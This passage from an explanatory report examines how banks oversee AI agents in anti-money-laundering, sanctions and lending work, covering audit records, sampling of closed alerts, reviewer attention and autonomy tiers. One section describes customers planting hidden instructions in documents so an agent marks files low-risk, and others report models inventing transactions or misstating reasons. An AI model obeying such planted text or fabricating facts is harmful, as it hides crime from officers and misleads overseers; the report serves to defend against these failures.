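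But a log can show a flawless procedure and a bad decision. In the payment example, it would show that two officers with enough authority approved the right payment before the deadline. It wouldn't show whether either of them noticed that the manufacturer had moved to its present address only a month earlier. The bank therefore needs to keep separate records of the agent's work, the gate's checks and the officers' reasoning:

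| Record | What it contains for the $250,000 payment | Who or what creates it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work | Model version and instructions; searches made and results returned; the version of the sanctions list; the memo | The bank's systems, as the agent works |
| The approvals | Both officers' identities and limits; the fingerprint; the times; the policy that required two people | The gate |
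| The officers' reasons | The evidence that each relied on, any doubts, and how they resolved them | Each officer, in their own words |

A useful reason from the officer might be: "Registration number and address both differ. I checked the Turkish company register myself. The company moved in May, but its previous address doesn't match the listed company's either." Another officer could check every part of this reason, whereas "Agree with analysis" adds nothing to the gate's record.

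If the agent drafts the officer's reasons, an examiner can't use them to find out what the officer thought. Some banks will still be tempted to do this, and the entries would be longer and better written. Even reasons the officer writes don't prove that the officer paid attention, but they make it easier to ask about a particular decision later.

### How long banks must keep the records

| Rule | How long | From when |
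|---|---|---|
| US: a SAR and its supporting documents | 5 years | The date of filing |
| US: records of transactions subject to sanctions rules | 10 years | The transaction or, for blocked property, the date it is unblocked |
| UK and EU: customer and transaction records under AML law | Generally 5 years | The end of the customer relationship, or the completion of a one-off transaction |

OFAC's record-keeping period rose from five years to 10 in March 2025. The agency made the change after Congress gave the government 10 years, instead of five, to bring cases over sanctions violations.

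These rules don't mention agents, so banks must work out which of an agent's records they cover. A memo that an investigator relied on when deciding to file a SAR is very probably a supporting document. It's less clear whether a list of the agent's database searches is one, but the list costs little to store and may be the only way to discover that the agent never looked at a second account. The five-year rule for SARs doesn't apply to an alert that the bank closed without filing. US banks needn't document those closures at all, so they are likely to keep the fewest records of decisions that nobody else sees.

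The four releases in Han's first study came out about two months apart. At that pace, a supplier would release about 60 versions in the ten years that a bank must keep its record of the $250,000 payment, and no bank should count on the supplier to keep all of them running. A bank can store the inputs and outputs of every case and accept that it won't be able to rerun them, or use a model that it keeps on its own computers. If it can't do either well enough to defend a decision, Han advises delegating less to the agent.

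UK and EU rules generally require banks to delete personal data from their AML records once the retention period ends, which is a problem if the audit log doesn't allow deletions. A bank can store customers' details in a separate database and put only a case number and a fingerprint in the log. It can then delete the details on time without altering the log. The bank must also restrict who can read the log, because an entry such as "SAR approved, 14:05" reveals that a report exists.

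## Can an agent that only sorts and drafts still determine the outcome?

Yes, because although approval gates and audit logs control what an agent does, it can settle many cases without doing anything that needs approval. It can close or hide a case so that no officer sees it, or place it near the end of a queue that nobody finishes. It can also leave evidence out of the file or write a draft that influences the officer's decision. Under EU law, that much influence can itself count as a decision, as in the SCHUFA case.

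Human staff do all of this too. A junior analyst who summarises an account for a senior officer also chooses what to include. But ten analysts have different blind spots, and colleagues notice some of them, whereas any blind spot an agent has affects every file.

### Alerts that no officer reads

Suppose a bank's monitoring system raises 10,000 alerts in a month, of which 200 are truly suspicious. The agent escalates 1,000 alerts, including 190 of the 200. An officer reads all 1,000 and recognises 90% of the suspicious ones, so the bank reports 171 cases:

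200 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 171.

This is a good result. If the officer had read all 10,000 alerts with the same care, she would have reported 180. Using the agent spared the bank 9,000 reviews, but it also led the bank to file nine fewer reports.

The officer missed 19 suspicious cases in files that she opened, and a colleague can reread those files. The agent missed another 10, which are among 9,000 alerts that it closed itself or that an analyst closed in bulk on its recommendation. The officer can't make up for the agent's misses. If the agent had escalated only 120 of the 200 suspicious cases, she would have reported 108, and even a perfect officer would have reported only 120. Her own record would look the same, because she would still recognise 90% of the suspicious cases she saw.

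A miss rate that high is realistic for a poorly designed agent. In Torres and colleagues' test on synthetic alerts, a language model that could not retrieve evidence caught only 60% of the alerts that needed escalation. Simple rules caught 78%, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated needed it, compared with 31% for the model.

How an agent is designed can matter more than which model it uses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests several ways of using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to triage 1,247 computer-security alerts. The best of five existing methods missed 40.4% of the attacks. A redesigned method with access to the same evidence missed 3.1%, or seven attacks, and cost about 11 cents per alert. Security alerts differ from money-laundering alerts, and a security team can more often establish what happened. Even so, a bank can't work out its agent's miss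 rate just from knowing which model it uses.

### How much a clean sample proves

A bank can look for missed cases by checking a random sample of closed alerts. If investigators check 300 of the 9,000 and find nothing suspicious, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closed alerts are missed cases, but that could still be nearly 90 cases.

In the example, the agent missed only 10 suspicious alerts, but the bank doesn't know that. Its sample could also have come back clean if the agent had missed nearly 90. With 90 missed, the month would have had 280 suspicious alerts, and the agent would have caught 68% of them instead of 95%.

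A tighter bound needs a much larger sample. As a rule of thumb, the sample size is three divided by the miss rate that the bank wants to rule out:

| Closed alerts checked, with no misses found | Miss rate ruled out | Cases among the 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 90 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 45 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 18 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

The figure in the last row is slightly too high. Because 3,000 alerts is a third of the closed pile, checking about 2,600 would be enough. Even so, the bank would have to read more than twice as many closed alerts as escalated ones. Finding even one suspicious case in a sample of 300 would also weaken the result considerably, because investigators could then only rule out rates above about 1.6%, or roughly 140 cases in the whole pile.

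All these figures assume that investigators recognise every suspicious alert they check. If they recognise 90%, as the officer does, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 100 missed cases instead of 90.

Targeted sampling finds faults with less reading because an agent's misses tend to cluster. In the security study, the seven missed attacks included all three alerts for service scanning. Three alerts are too few to prove a weakness, but they are a good reason to look at more alerts of that kind. A bank might sample customers with an earlier SAR, alerts just below the agent's escalation cut-off, and accounts with records the agent couldn't open.

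Suppose that eight of the 10 missed cases are in a group of 600 alerts on customers with earlier SARs. If investigators check a random 300 of those 600, they will almost certainly find at least one missed case. If they drew the 300 at random from the whole pile instead, they would find at least one only about 29% of the time.

But a targeted sample finds problems only where the bank thought to look, and its results don't give a miss rate for the whole pile. A bank needs both random and targeted samples, and should record which alerts it chose at random.

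### The end of the queue

An agent can keep a case from an officer without closing it, by ranking it low. Suppose officers have time for only 800 of the 1,000 escalated alerts. The 200 lowest-ranked alerts wait until the next month, when hundreds of new alerts go ahead of them. Those 200 include about 38 suspicious cases if the agent ranks no better than chance, but might include only five if it ranks well. Either way, the bank's records still list the alerts as "pending", although nobody is likely to read them.

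Hsu and colleagues grade setting priorities as fully reversible and closing a case as only semi-reversible. The first grade is technically right, since anyone can reorder a queue. But an alert left at the bottom for six months goes uninvestigated, just as a closed one does, and the customer has had that time to move the money.

The risk that an agent's ranking will determine the outcome is greatest in AML work. A US lender has a deadline for answering most loan applications, and a customer whose payment is on hold will soon call the bank, but a customer flagged for suspicious activity won't press the bank to review the alert. Because the US deadline for filing a suspicious activity report generally starts only after a review, a low rank can delay a report for months without an obvious breach.

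A bank can raise an alert's priority as it ages, or have officers choose one in ten of their cases at random from the whole queue. If officers review 800 cases a month, random selection fills 80 places that would otherwise go to higher-ranked alerts. If the agent ranks well, most of those 80 will be harmless.

### Evidence that never reaches the file

An officer who does open a case can still lack the most important fact. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often a short summary changes a decision. A small language model summarized 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers of large US companies discuss their results, cutting each section to about 4% of its length. Two other models then judged each company's outlook as good, neutral or bad, once from the full text and once from the summary.

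The judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings. Some of that was chance, because the models' judgment also changed 7.0% of the time when they reread the full text. For transcripts of investor calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The summaries could change a judgment without stating anything false. They tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons that put them in context. These contextual facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgments returned to the original. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored only 16–19%.

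No people took part in the study, and an officer might notice that a summary looked too neat. A credit memo is also usually longer than 4% of the length of its sources. But the same kind of loss could easily happen in a loan file. For example, an agent could shorten "Deposits match turnover once we include an account at another bank, which we have not seen" to "Deposits match turnover", which omits that the match depends on an unseen account.

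Long documents are still difficult for the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, reported in September on a benchmark of 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. Models had to combine evidence from text, tables, footnotes and exclusions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met every expert criterion in only 33.2% of tasks. This standard is strict because each document has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one 92% of the time would meet them all only about a third of the time. But even one omission may matter to a credit approver, for example if it is a footnote about a loan guarantee.

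Omissions are also harder to detect than inventions because they leave no sentence for a reviewer to check against the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested automatic detectors on 80 pairs of summaries. In each pair, one summary included a particular fact and the other left it out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing detector tested scored 0.640.

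Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes. It scored between 0.764 and 0.825, but a simpler version fell to about 0.6 after they corrected for changes in wording. For all the detectors, somebody had also already specified which fact to look for, an advantage a bank often lacks.

People may have the same difficulty. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares AI drafts that clinicians used with drafts they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, against 0.69 in the discarded ones, and had fewer obvious errors, such as the wrong patient's name. But failures to escalate a patient's care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts. That difference is only one or two messages out of 132, so it is weak evidence at most.

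The alert-triage example from Hsu and colleagues has a pass-or-fail condition against invented facts but none for omitted evidence or missed cases. An agent that never mentions the teller's note about the $10,000 form could still meet every condition. A bank that uses Hsu and colleagues' form should also test the agent on files in which one known fact decides the case, and count how often the memo includes that fact.

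### Facts that the agent invents

Invented details are easier to catch, but they still occur in AML drafts. In tests by Naik and colleagues, older models invented transactions despite explicit instructions not to add information. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a system for finding money mules (people who move criminal money through their accounts), warns of a subtler error. The system's narratives occasionally misstate why the detection model flagged an account, despite restrictive instructions and periodic human review. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

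Ordinary software can do this too. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes an AML system that used the same fixed template for explanations about specific payments and explanations about only an overall indicator. For the second kind, the template produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", as though there were payments to look at. The developers fixed this by giving each kind its own wording.

Models differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of admitting it doesn't know. The lowest rate is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. In September, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra at 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous flagship. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59% in November,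 though the firm had removed some easy questions in between.

These figures cover only questions that the model fails to answer correctly, so they don't mean that half the statements in a memo are false. The test also relies on memory, while a bank's agent works from documents, so the figures are most relevant when a document is missing. If the file has no birth date for a supplier's director, a model that tends to guess may make one up. A low rate isn't enough by itself, since a very small model scores 8%, and a model can achieve a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer.

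### The first thing the officer reads

An agent can influence an officer even if its file is complete and accurate. The memo on the shop owner who deposited $9,500 four times could open with "A long-standing customer deposited cash from retail sales" or "A customer made four deposits just below the reporting threshold in eight days". Both are true, and the same evidence could follow either.

Psychologists call the pull of an early figure or opinion anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing an anchor either before or after the background information. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor first, and 68% when they saw it last. If an agent rated a customer's risk at 20 when the right answer was 80, the equivalent estimates would be about 51 and 61. Both groups stayed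 too close to the anchor, so showing the recommendation later reduces its pull but doesn't remove it.

AI suggestions also sway experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI's estimate had almost as much weight in their final answers as their own first estimates. Their answers generally improved, because the AI was often right, but in about 7% of consultations an expert gave up a correct judgment after bad advice from the AI.

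A recommendation can also discourage an officer from admitting that she doesn't know. This matters in sanctions work, where the right response to an unclear match is often to ask for a passport. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. When participants could win or lose money on each answer, the share fell from 39% to 7%. In another experiment, with no money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

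A sanctions officer has more training and more to lose than someone answering film questions, so the effect may well be smaller. A bank can still make it easier for officers to express uncertainty by putting "more evidence needed" beside "release" and "block" on the screen, and by not counting that choice as an unfinished case in their statistics.

The draft's wording can also remain after people edit it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), novices edited AI descriptions of videos, and most left some subtle errors in place. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Neither group consisted of bank officers, but the second result shows how a draft can become the official record unedited.

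### Text planted in a customer's documents

Customers and their business partners write much of what an agent reads, including invoices, company websites and payment references. A dishonest customer can plant text there for the agent, such as an instruction to treat the file as low-risk. The text may be invisible to a person who opens the same document.

An approval gate won't necessarily stop planted text from influencing the outcome. If the text leads an agent to recommend closing an alert, the agent is still acting within its permissions. The text could also lead it to rank an alert lower or leave out a document, and the officer would see only an ordinary-looking file.

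A bank can reduce the risk by having one component extract fixed items, such as dates and amounts, and pass only those to the component that makes recommendations. This may leave out useful context, such as a supplier's explanation of a late payment. The bank can also compare the text the software reads with what a person would see on the page, and send files with hidden text to an investigator. Some of these files will be harmless, because ordinary documents also contain hidden text. Neither measure stops every attack, so the bank should also plant harmless test instructions in sample files and check whether the agent's recommendations change.

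### What better files cost

Reviewing random cases is the only remedy here that can reveal what the agent never shows officers. The bank's own systems, not the agent, should choose these cases and show them without a rank or recommendation. Adding 100 closed alerts a month to the officer's 1,000 would increase her reading by 10%, and nearly all of the extra alerts would be harmless. If she found no misses in a year's 1,200 extra alerts, the bank could rule out miss rates above 0.25%, or about 22 missed alerts in each month's closed pile.

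That works only if the agent stays the same all year. If the supplier releases a new model every two months, as in Han's tests, the bank will have checked only 200 alerts on each version and can rule out only rates above 1.5%. The bank can partly make up for the smaller samples by running each new version on alerts that officers have already checked.

Linking each claim to its source makes fabricated claims easier to find, as long as someone opens the links. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests an AI reviewer that checks AI drafts against company statements, looking up one line at a time. The reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. Software can check every figure in a memo this way at little cost, which leaves the officer to judge whether each source supports the claim beside it. Links don't reveal omissions, so the file should also list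 the documents that the agent retrieved but didn't cite, and those it couldn't open.

A required list of contrary evidence deals with omissions more directly. Lee and colleagues tested a similar idea, instructing the model to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point. The share of changed judgments on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, and the cost of running the model rose by about a fifth. Using two models and checking their disagreements against the source lowered the share to 19.5%, for about three cents per filing. These improvements are cheap, but 19.5% is still far above the 7.0% from rereading the full text.

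The agent still chooses what goes on such a list, and it may include trivial points. A bank can avoid this by specifying some of the items itself. For a structuring alert, it might require every file to have entries for tellers' notes, the customer's other accounts and any earlier SARs, and allow "not searched" as an entry. Legal software is moving in a similar direction. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries will contain errors and aims to show the reviewer which facts are missing and which claims have no support.

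The most labour-intensive remedy is to have the officer form a view before she sees the recommendation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 members of the public, who judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. Participants who judged before seeing the AI's assessment did better when the AI was wrong (66.2% got the case right, against 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first) but worse when it was right (35.1% against 63.2%).

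Most of the benefit of judging first also disappeared once people saw the wrong assessment. Of those who had judged first, 43.2% then gave the right answer, against 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The bank should therefore record the officer's first view and send the case to a second reader if she changes her mind after seeing the recommendation.

If this procedure adds four minutes per file, a bank with 1,000 alerts a month would spend about 67 extra hours on it each month. The officer also needs evidence the agent did not select, such as a plain account history from ordinary software. Otherwise, she would base her first view on the agent's choices. A bank could reserve the procedure for cases where a mistake is hardest to undo, such as releasing a large payment after a possible sanctions match, and for a random sample of the rest.

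## Do officers really review what they approve?

Some do, but an officer's name on a file doesn't prove that the officer reviewed it. In several lending experiments, people improved on a machine's recommendations when they had useful information and could see the machine's reasons. In other experiments, reviewers accepted bad advice or ignored good advice. A bank therefore has to measure how its own officers review. Approval times and rejection rates give some indication, but planting errors in the files is a more direct test.

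### Bankers who ignored good advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Each banker chose one loan applicant from each of 12 pairs.

The applicants were members of the public who had earlier played a game for real money. Each had received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to pay back. A banker's pay depended on what a chosen applicant had repaid. Some bankers decided alone, while others saw grades from a "generic" AI model, which took gender and nationality into account, or from a "fair" model, which didn't.

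| Average repayment on a loan of 100 | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers without AI did about as well as chance, and AI advice didn't improve their results. Across both professions, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, calls this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better.

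Although participants ignored most of the advice, the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Participants rated the two models as equally fair, even though the team had told them how each one worked. Participants who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than the others, so a bank learns little by asking its officers whether they depend on an agent.

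The task was artificial, and the AI's advantage may look larger than it was because the team didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants. The bankers also had only the six facts about each applicant that the AI was given. They couldn't call applicants or ask for documents, so they had little to add.

### When loan officers improve on the machine

Researchers have doubted for decades that people can supervise machines well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to watch a process that rarely fails and take over when it does, and that watching prepares them badly for taking over. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in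 *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although the combination helped when the people were better than the AI.

Later studies in real lending are more encouraging and help explain when review works. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together. They varied how much information the people had and whether those people could see the algorithm's reasons. In all four conditions, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

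Tian Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains came from correcting a small number of its mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons didn't make evaluators disagree much more, but it helped them choose the right cases to dispute, especially when the reasons contradicted each other. For example, a memo might praise a bakery's steady cash flow and then recommend refusal because of weak cash flow. The corrections mainly led to approvals for good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, without a significant rise in risky approvals.

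In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a study at a large Asian microloan company, human evaluators who had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations reduced the default rate significantly below that of the machine alone. Evaluators who had only one of the two added nothing.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that had fully automated its decisions in 2021 and brought loan officers back in 2023. An AI model recommends whether to lend and on what terms. An officer then holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application, makes the decision and records the reasons. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each approved loan with the profit they calculated for the AI's terms. On average, the officers added value, but their contribution varied widely, with a standard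 deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. Converted into percentage points of that amount, the main effects were roughly these:

| What Chen and colleagues found in the records | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Notes on matters such as business prospects, family support or the reason for a lawsuit | +0.2 to +0.5 |
| A shared hometown with the borrower, weak monitoring of remote staff, or pressure to approve more loans | −0.6 to −1.0 |
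| Signs of fatigue or of distrust of the AI | −0.2 to −1.4 |

This study is observational, so other differences between loans may explain part of these effects. It also covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good borrowers the officers refused.

*Second Opinions*, a study of the US online lending platform LendingClub, comes closer to isolating the effect of review because the platform chose some borrowers at random for a human check. The study compares borrowers with identical credit profiles. The human reviewers raised interest rates, and their changes predicted later defaults better than the AI's assessment alone, so the reviewers had evidently noticed something the model had not captured.

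*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. This suggests that calling the applicant may help a bank officer more than rereading the agent's memo.

People are also poor at judging how much weight to give their own information. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people gave the algorithm's forecast about the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. As a result, they deferred too much when they had useful information and too little when they had none. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. An officer who knows that the agent was not given the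 tellers' notes has a good reason to read them.

Officers who override freely can easily do harm. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two methods did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

Most of these lending studies used models that produce a score or a recommendation, and a well-written memo may persuade officers more. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial closer to current practice, which gives a random group of bank loan officers an assistant built on general AI models and compares approval rates and loan performance. The trial was due to end in September 2026.

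### Less evidence on alerts and fraud

There is less evidence on compliance analysts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) finds that evaluations of language models in these workflows largely omit tests with people. A developer may test whether a narrative matches the data, but not whether an analyst would notice a mismatch.

An experiment on investment advice suggests that people can also make worse judgements than AI models. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13–14% of high-risk investments, while AI models endorsed almost none. The human advisers were also more likely than the models to withhold warnings from investors who were keen to proceed. But the models endorsed only 44.1% of low-risk investments, against 78.3% for the human advisers. If bank officers behave similarly,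 a customer who pushes hard for a payment may persuade an officer to overrule a correct warning. A bank might therefore require a second opinion when an officer overrules a warning under such pressure.

Human involvement can also reassure customers without improving the work. A large European savings bank gave its bankers the final say over AI-generated investment advice, according to *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025). This didn't lower the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more readily than advice from AI alone. The special-issue introduction attributes their greater willingness to emotional trust, since they didn't think the banker had improved the advice. An officer's signature on a loan refusal could have the same effect even if she barely read the file.

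### Why attention fades

Automation bias seems to be weaker among experts doing their own jobs than among participants in many laboratory studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias had experts doing work that suited their training. Bank officers resemble these experts, but only if the bank gives them time and a reason to check.

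A good agent weakens that reason. Suppose a thorough check of a file takes 10 minutes. If the agent makes a mistake in one file in 50, an officer who checks everything finds a mistake about every eight hours. If a better agent makes a mistake in one file in 500, she finds one about every 83 hours, or two working weeks. By then she has seen hundreds of correct memos and has good grounds for trusting the next one.

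In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model in which a better AI can lead to worse results because people stop paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 files and an alert officer catches 80% of them, so 40 get through. If a better agent makes only 50 mistakes but the officer has stopped checking, all 50 get through. The problem disappears if the agent improves enough. If it made only 20 mistakes, fewer would get through than in the first case, even without review.

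Disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong ones if the correction took extra effort or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Many bank systems would create the same imbalance, because an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but may have to write a paragraph and answer her manager's questions to reject it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would make the effort more even, although it would slow down every approval.

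More AI-written text doesn't necessarily help people judge a model's advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with a model's advice. Adding an analysis written by a language model changed neither their accuracy nor how often they accepted wrong advice.

### Four minutes per file

An officer with 120 files to approve in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, if she takes no breaks or phone calls. Reading a 1,000-word memo at 250 words a minute takes all four, so she can check some of it against the bank statements only if she leaves part of the memo unread.

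Other reviewers have much more time. At the Chinese lender, the meetings alone would limit an officer to 16 applications a day. The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* sent 302 alerts in a month to a team of three full-time analysts, or about five per analyst per working day. The analysts said its narratives helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. This saves effort, but a misleading narrative could also lead an analyst not to investigate.

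Raising the average review time from four minutes per file to 10 would require two and a half times as many officers. A bank that won't pay for that could keep the four-minute average but have each officer spend one minute on each of 100 routine files and 19 minutes on each of the other 20. Most of the protection would then depend on who or what picked the 20. If the agent picked them, a problem it missed in a file could also keep that file from getting a careful review.

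### Five autonomy tiers

The Agent Reliability Profile, the draft standard from Hsu and colleagues, has a rule for deployments in which human approval has become a formality. The Profile grades each deployment by what the agent does and by who takes over when it can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests; a person does the task | Not applicable |
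| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps; a person approves every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover |
| T4 | Works within limits without approval at the time; software blocks anything else | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

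A sixth label, U, marks deployments whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. The bank must fix or suspend such a deployment, or formally accept a high risk.

The alert-triage agent in the draft's worked example is in T2 because an analyst approves each disposition. To earn that grade, the bank needs more than a software setting that requires approval. It needs an approval log showing that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows that reviewers consistently accept proposals reflexively, the deployment belongs in T3, whatever its settings. The bank's claim that the agent works reliably at T2 has then failed, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

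The rule is sound, but classifying such a deployment as T3 may overstate its safeguards. A proper T3 agent detects difficult cases and hands them to a person. A T2 agent whose officer approves everything may have no triggers for doing this, because its designers expected a person to examine every case. The bank would need either to add these triggers and test them, including how quickly an officer can take over, or to restore real review. Hsu and colleagues think a well-designed T4 deployment could be safer than a T3 deployment that relies on an inattentive person.

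The boundary at the bottom of the scale is also unclear. An agent that only drafts sanctions memos could fit T0, since an officer releases the payment herself. But Hsu and colleagues place the alert-triage agent in T2, even though it too only reads, drafts and recommends. A bank that chose T0 for its sanctions agent might never examine the approval logs, so treating any agent that recommends a disposition as T2 would be safer.

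### What an approval log shows

The Profile's main indicators are approval time, edits and rejections. Each can expose a serious problem. If an analyst closes 40 alerts in three minutes, she hasn't read them. In less obvious cases, the numbers are ambiguous:

| Indicator | Worrying sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Most approvals take a few seconds | The officer read the files earlier, in another system |
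| Edits | Officers almost never change a draft | The drafts are good, or officers correct them by rejecting them |
| Rejections | Officers accept every recommendation | The agent made no mistakes in that period |

Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of files and an officer reviews 120 files a day. An officer who made no errors would reject two or three a day on average, so a single day with no rejections could be luck. Over a month of 2,400 files, that officer would reject about 48, so a total of zero would be alarming. But an officer who rejected 48 files at random would have the same rejection rate and would catch only about one of the mistakes.

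Another reason agreement is ambiguous is that an officer who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same conclusion independently or simply followed the agent. Recording her view before she sees the recommendation, which is the remedy for anchoring, also distinguishes these two cases. The experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) uses the same method.

The Profile also calls for checking whether the screen shows exactly what an approval will affect and what the consequences are, and for checking the quality of a sample of reviews. A second officer who rereads 50 approved files can see whether the first missed a duplicated loan payment, which approval times wouldn't reveal. Even an independent assessor needs the bank's own logs for this part of the Profile, because a laboratory test can't show how officers behave on a busy workday.

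### Testing with planted errors

Hsu and colleagues also propose "habituation testing", in which the bank occasionally inserts a proposal that contains a material error and counts how often reviewers notice. The system blocks the action before it takes effect, so if an officer approves a planted refusal, no real applicant receives a letter.

Suppose a bank plants 20 errors in an officer's files over a month and she catches 12. That is 60%, but with only 20 tests, the 95% interval for her true catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%. If her true rate were 36%, she would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or more, and if it were 81%, she would have about the same chance of catching 12 or fewer. She might be missing anywhere from just under a fifth to nearly two-thirds of errors.

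More tests narrow the range:

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |

A bank could reach 200 planted errors by putting 20 in the files of each of 10 officers. But the result would be the team's overall catch rate, which could be high even if one officer caught almost nothing.

Such a test lets the bank estimate the catch rate in Nagaraj and Lee's model. Their simulation required a rate of 98%, and a team would have to catch about 150 planted errors without missing any to show with 95% confidence that it reaches that rate. A 60% catch rate would leave the simulated expected shortfall at about $59,000, more than 20 times the bank's limit.

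The overall rate can also hide which kinds of error an officer misses. An officer who caught all 10 planted arithmetic errors but only 2 of 10 omissions, such as a missing teller's note, would still score 12 out of 20. In that case, the bank should give her better access to the original records.

The bank also needs to count how often officers reject correct files, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 20 planted errors but cause a great deal of harm. A request for more evidence should count as a catch if it concerns the planted error.

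Frequent tests with planted errors may change how carefully officers review. An officer who reviews 2,400 files a month from an agent that is wrong in 0.2% of them would see about five real errors. If the bank plants 20 more, four-fifths of the errors in her files are artificial. The tests will probably make her more alert. That may be good for customers, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the testing continues.

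### Gaming, fairness and missing thresholds

Once officers know that the bank tracks approval times, they can leave a file open while they answer email. They can raise their edit rate by moving commas and their rejection rate by sending back a few harmless files. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, but officers will warn each other if the bank keeps reusing the same error, such as a duplicated loan.

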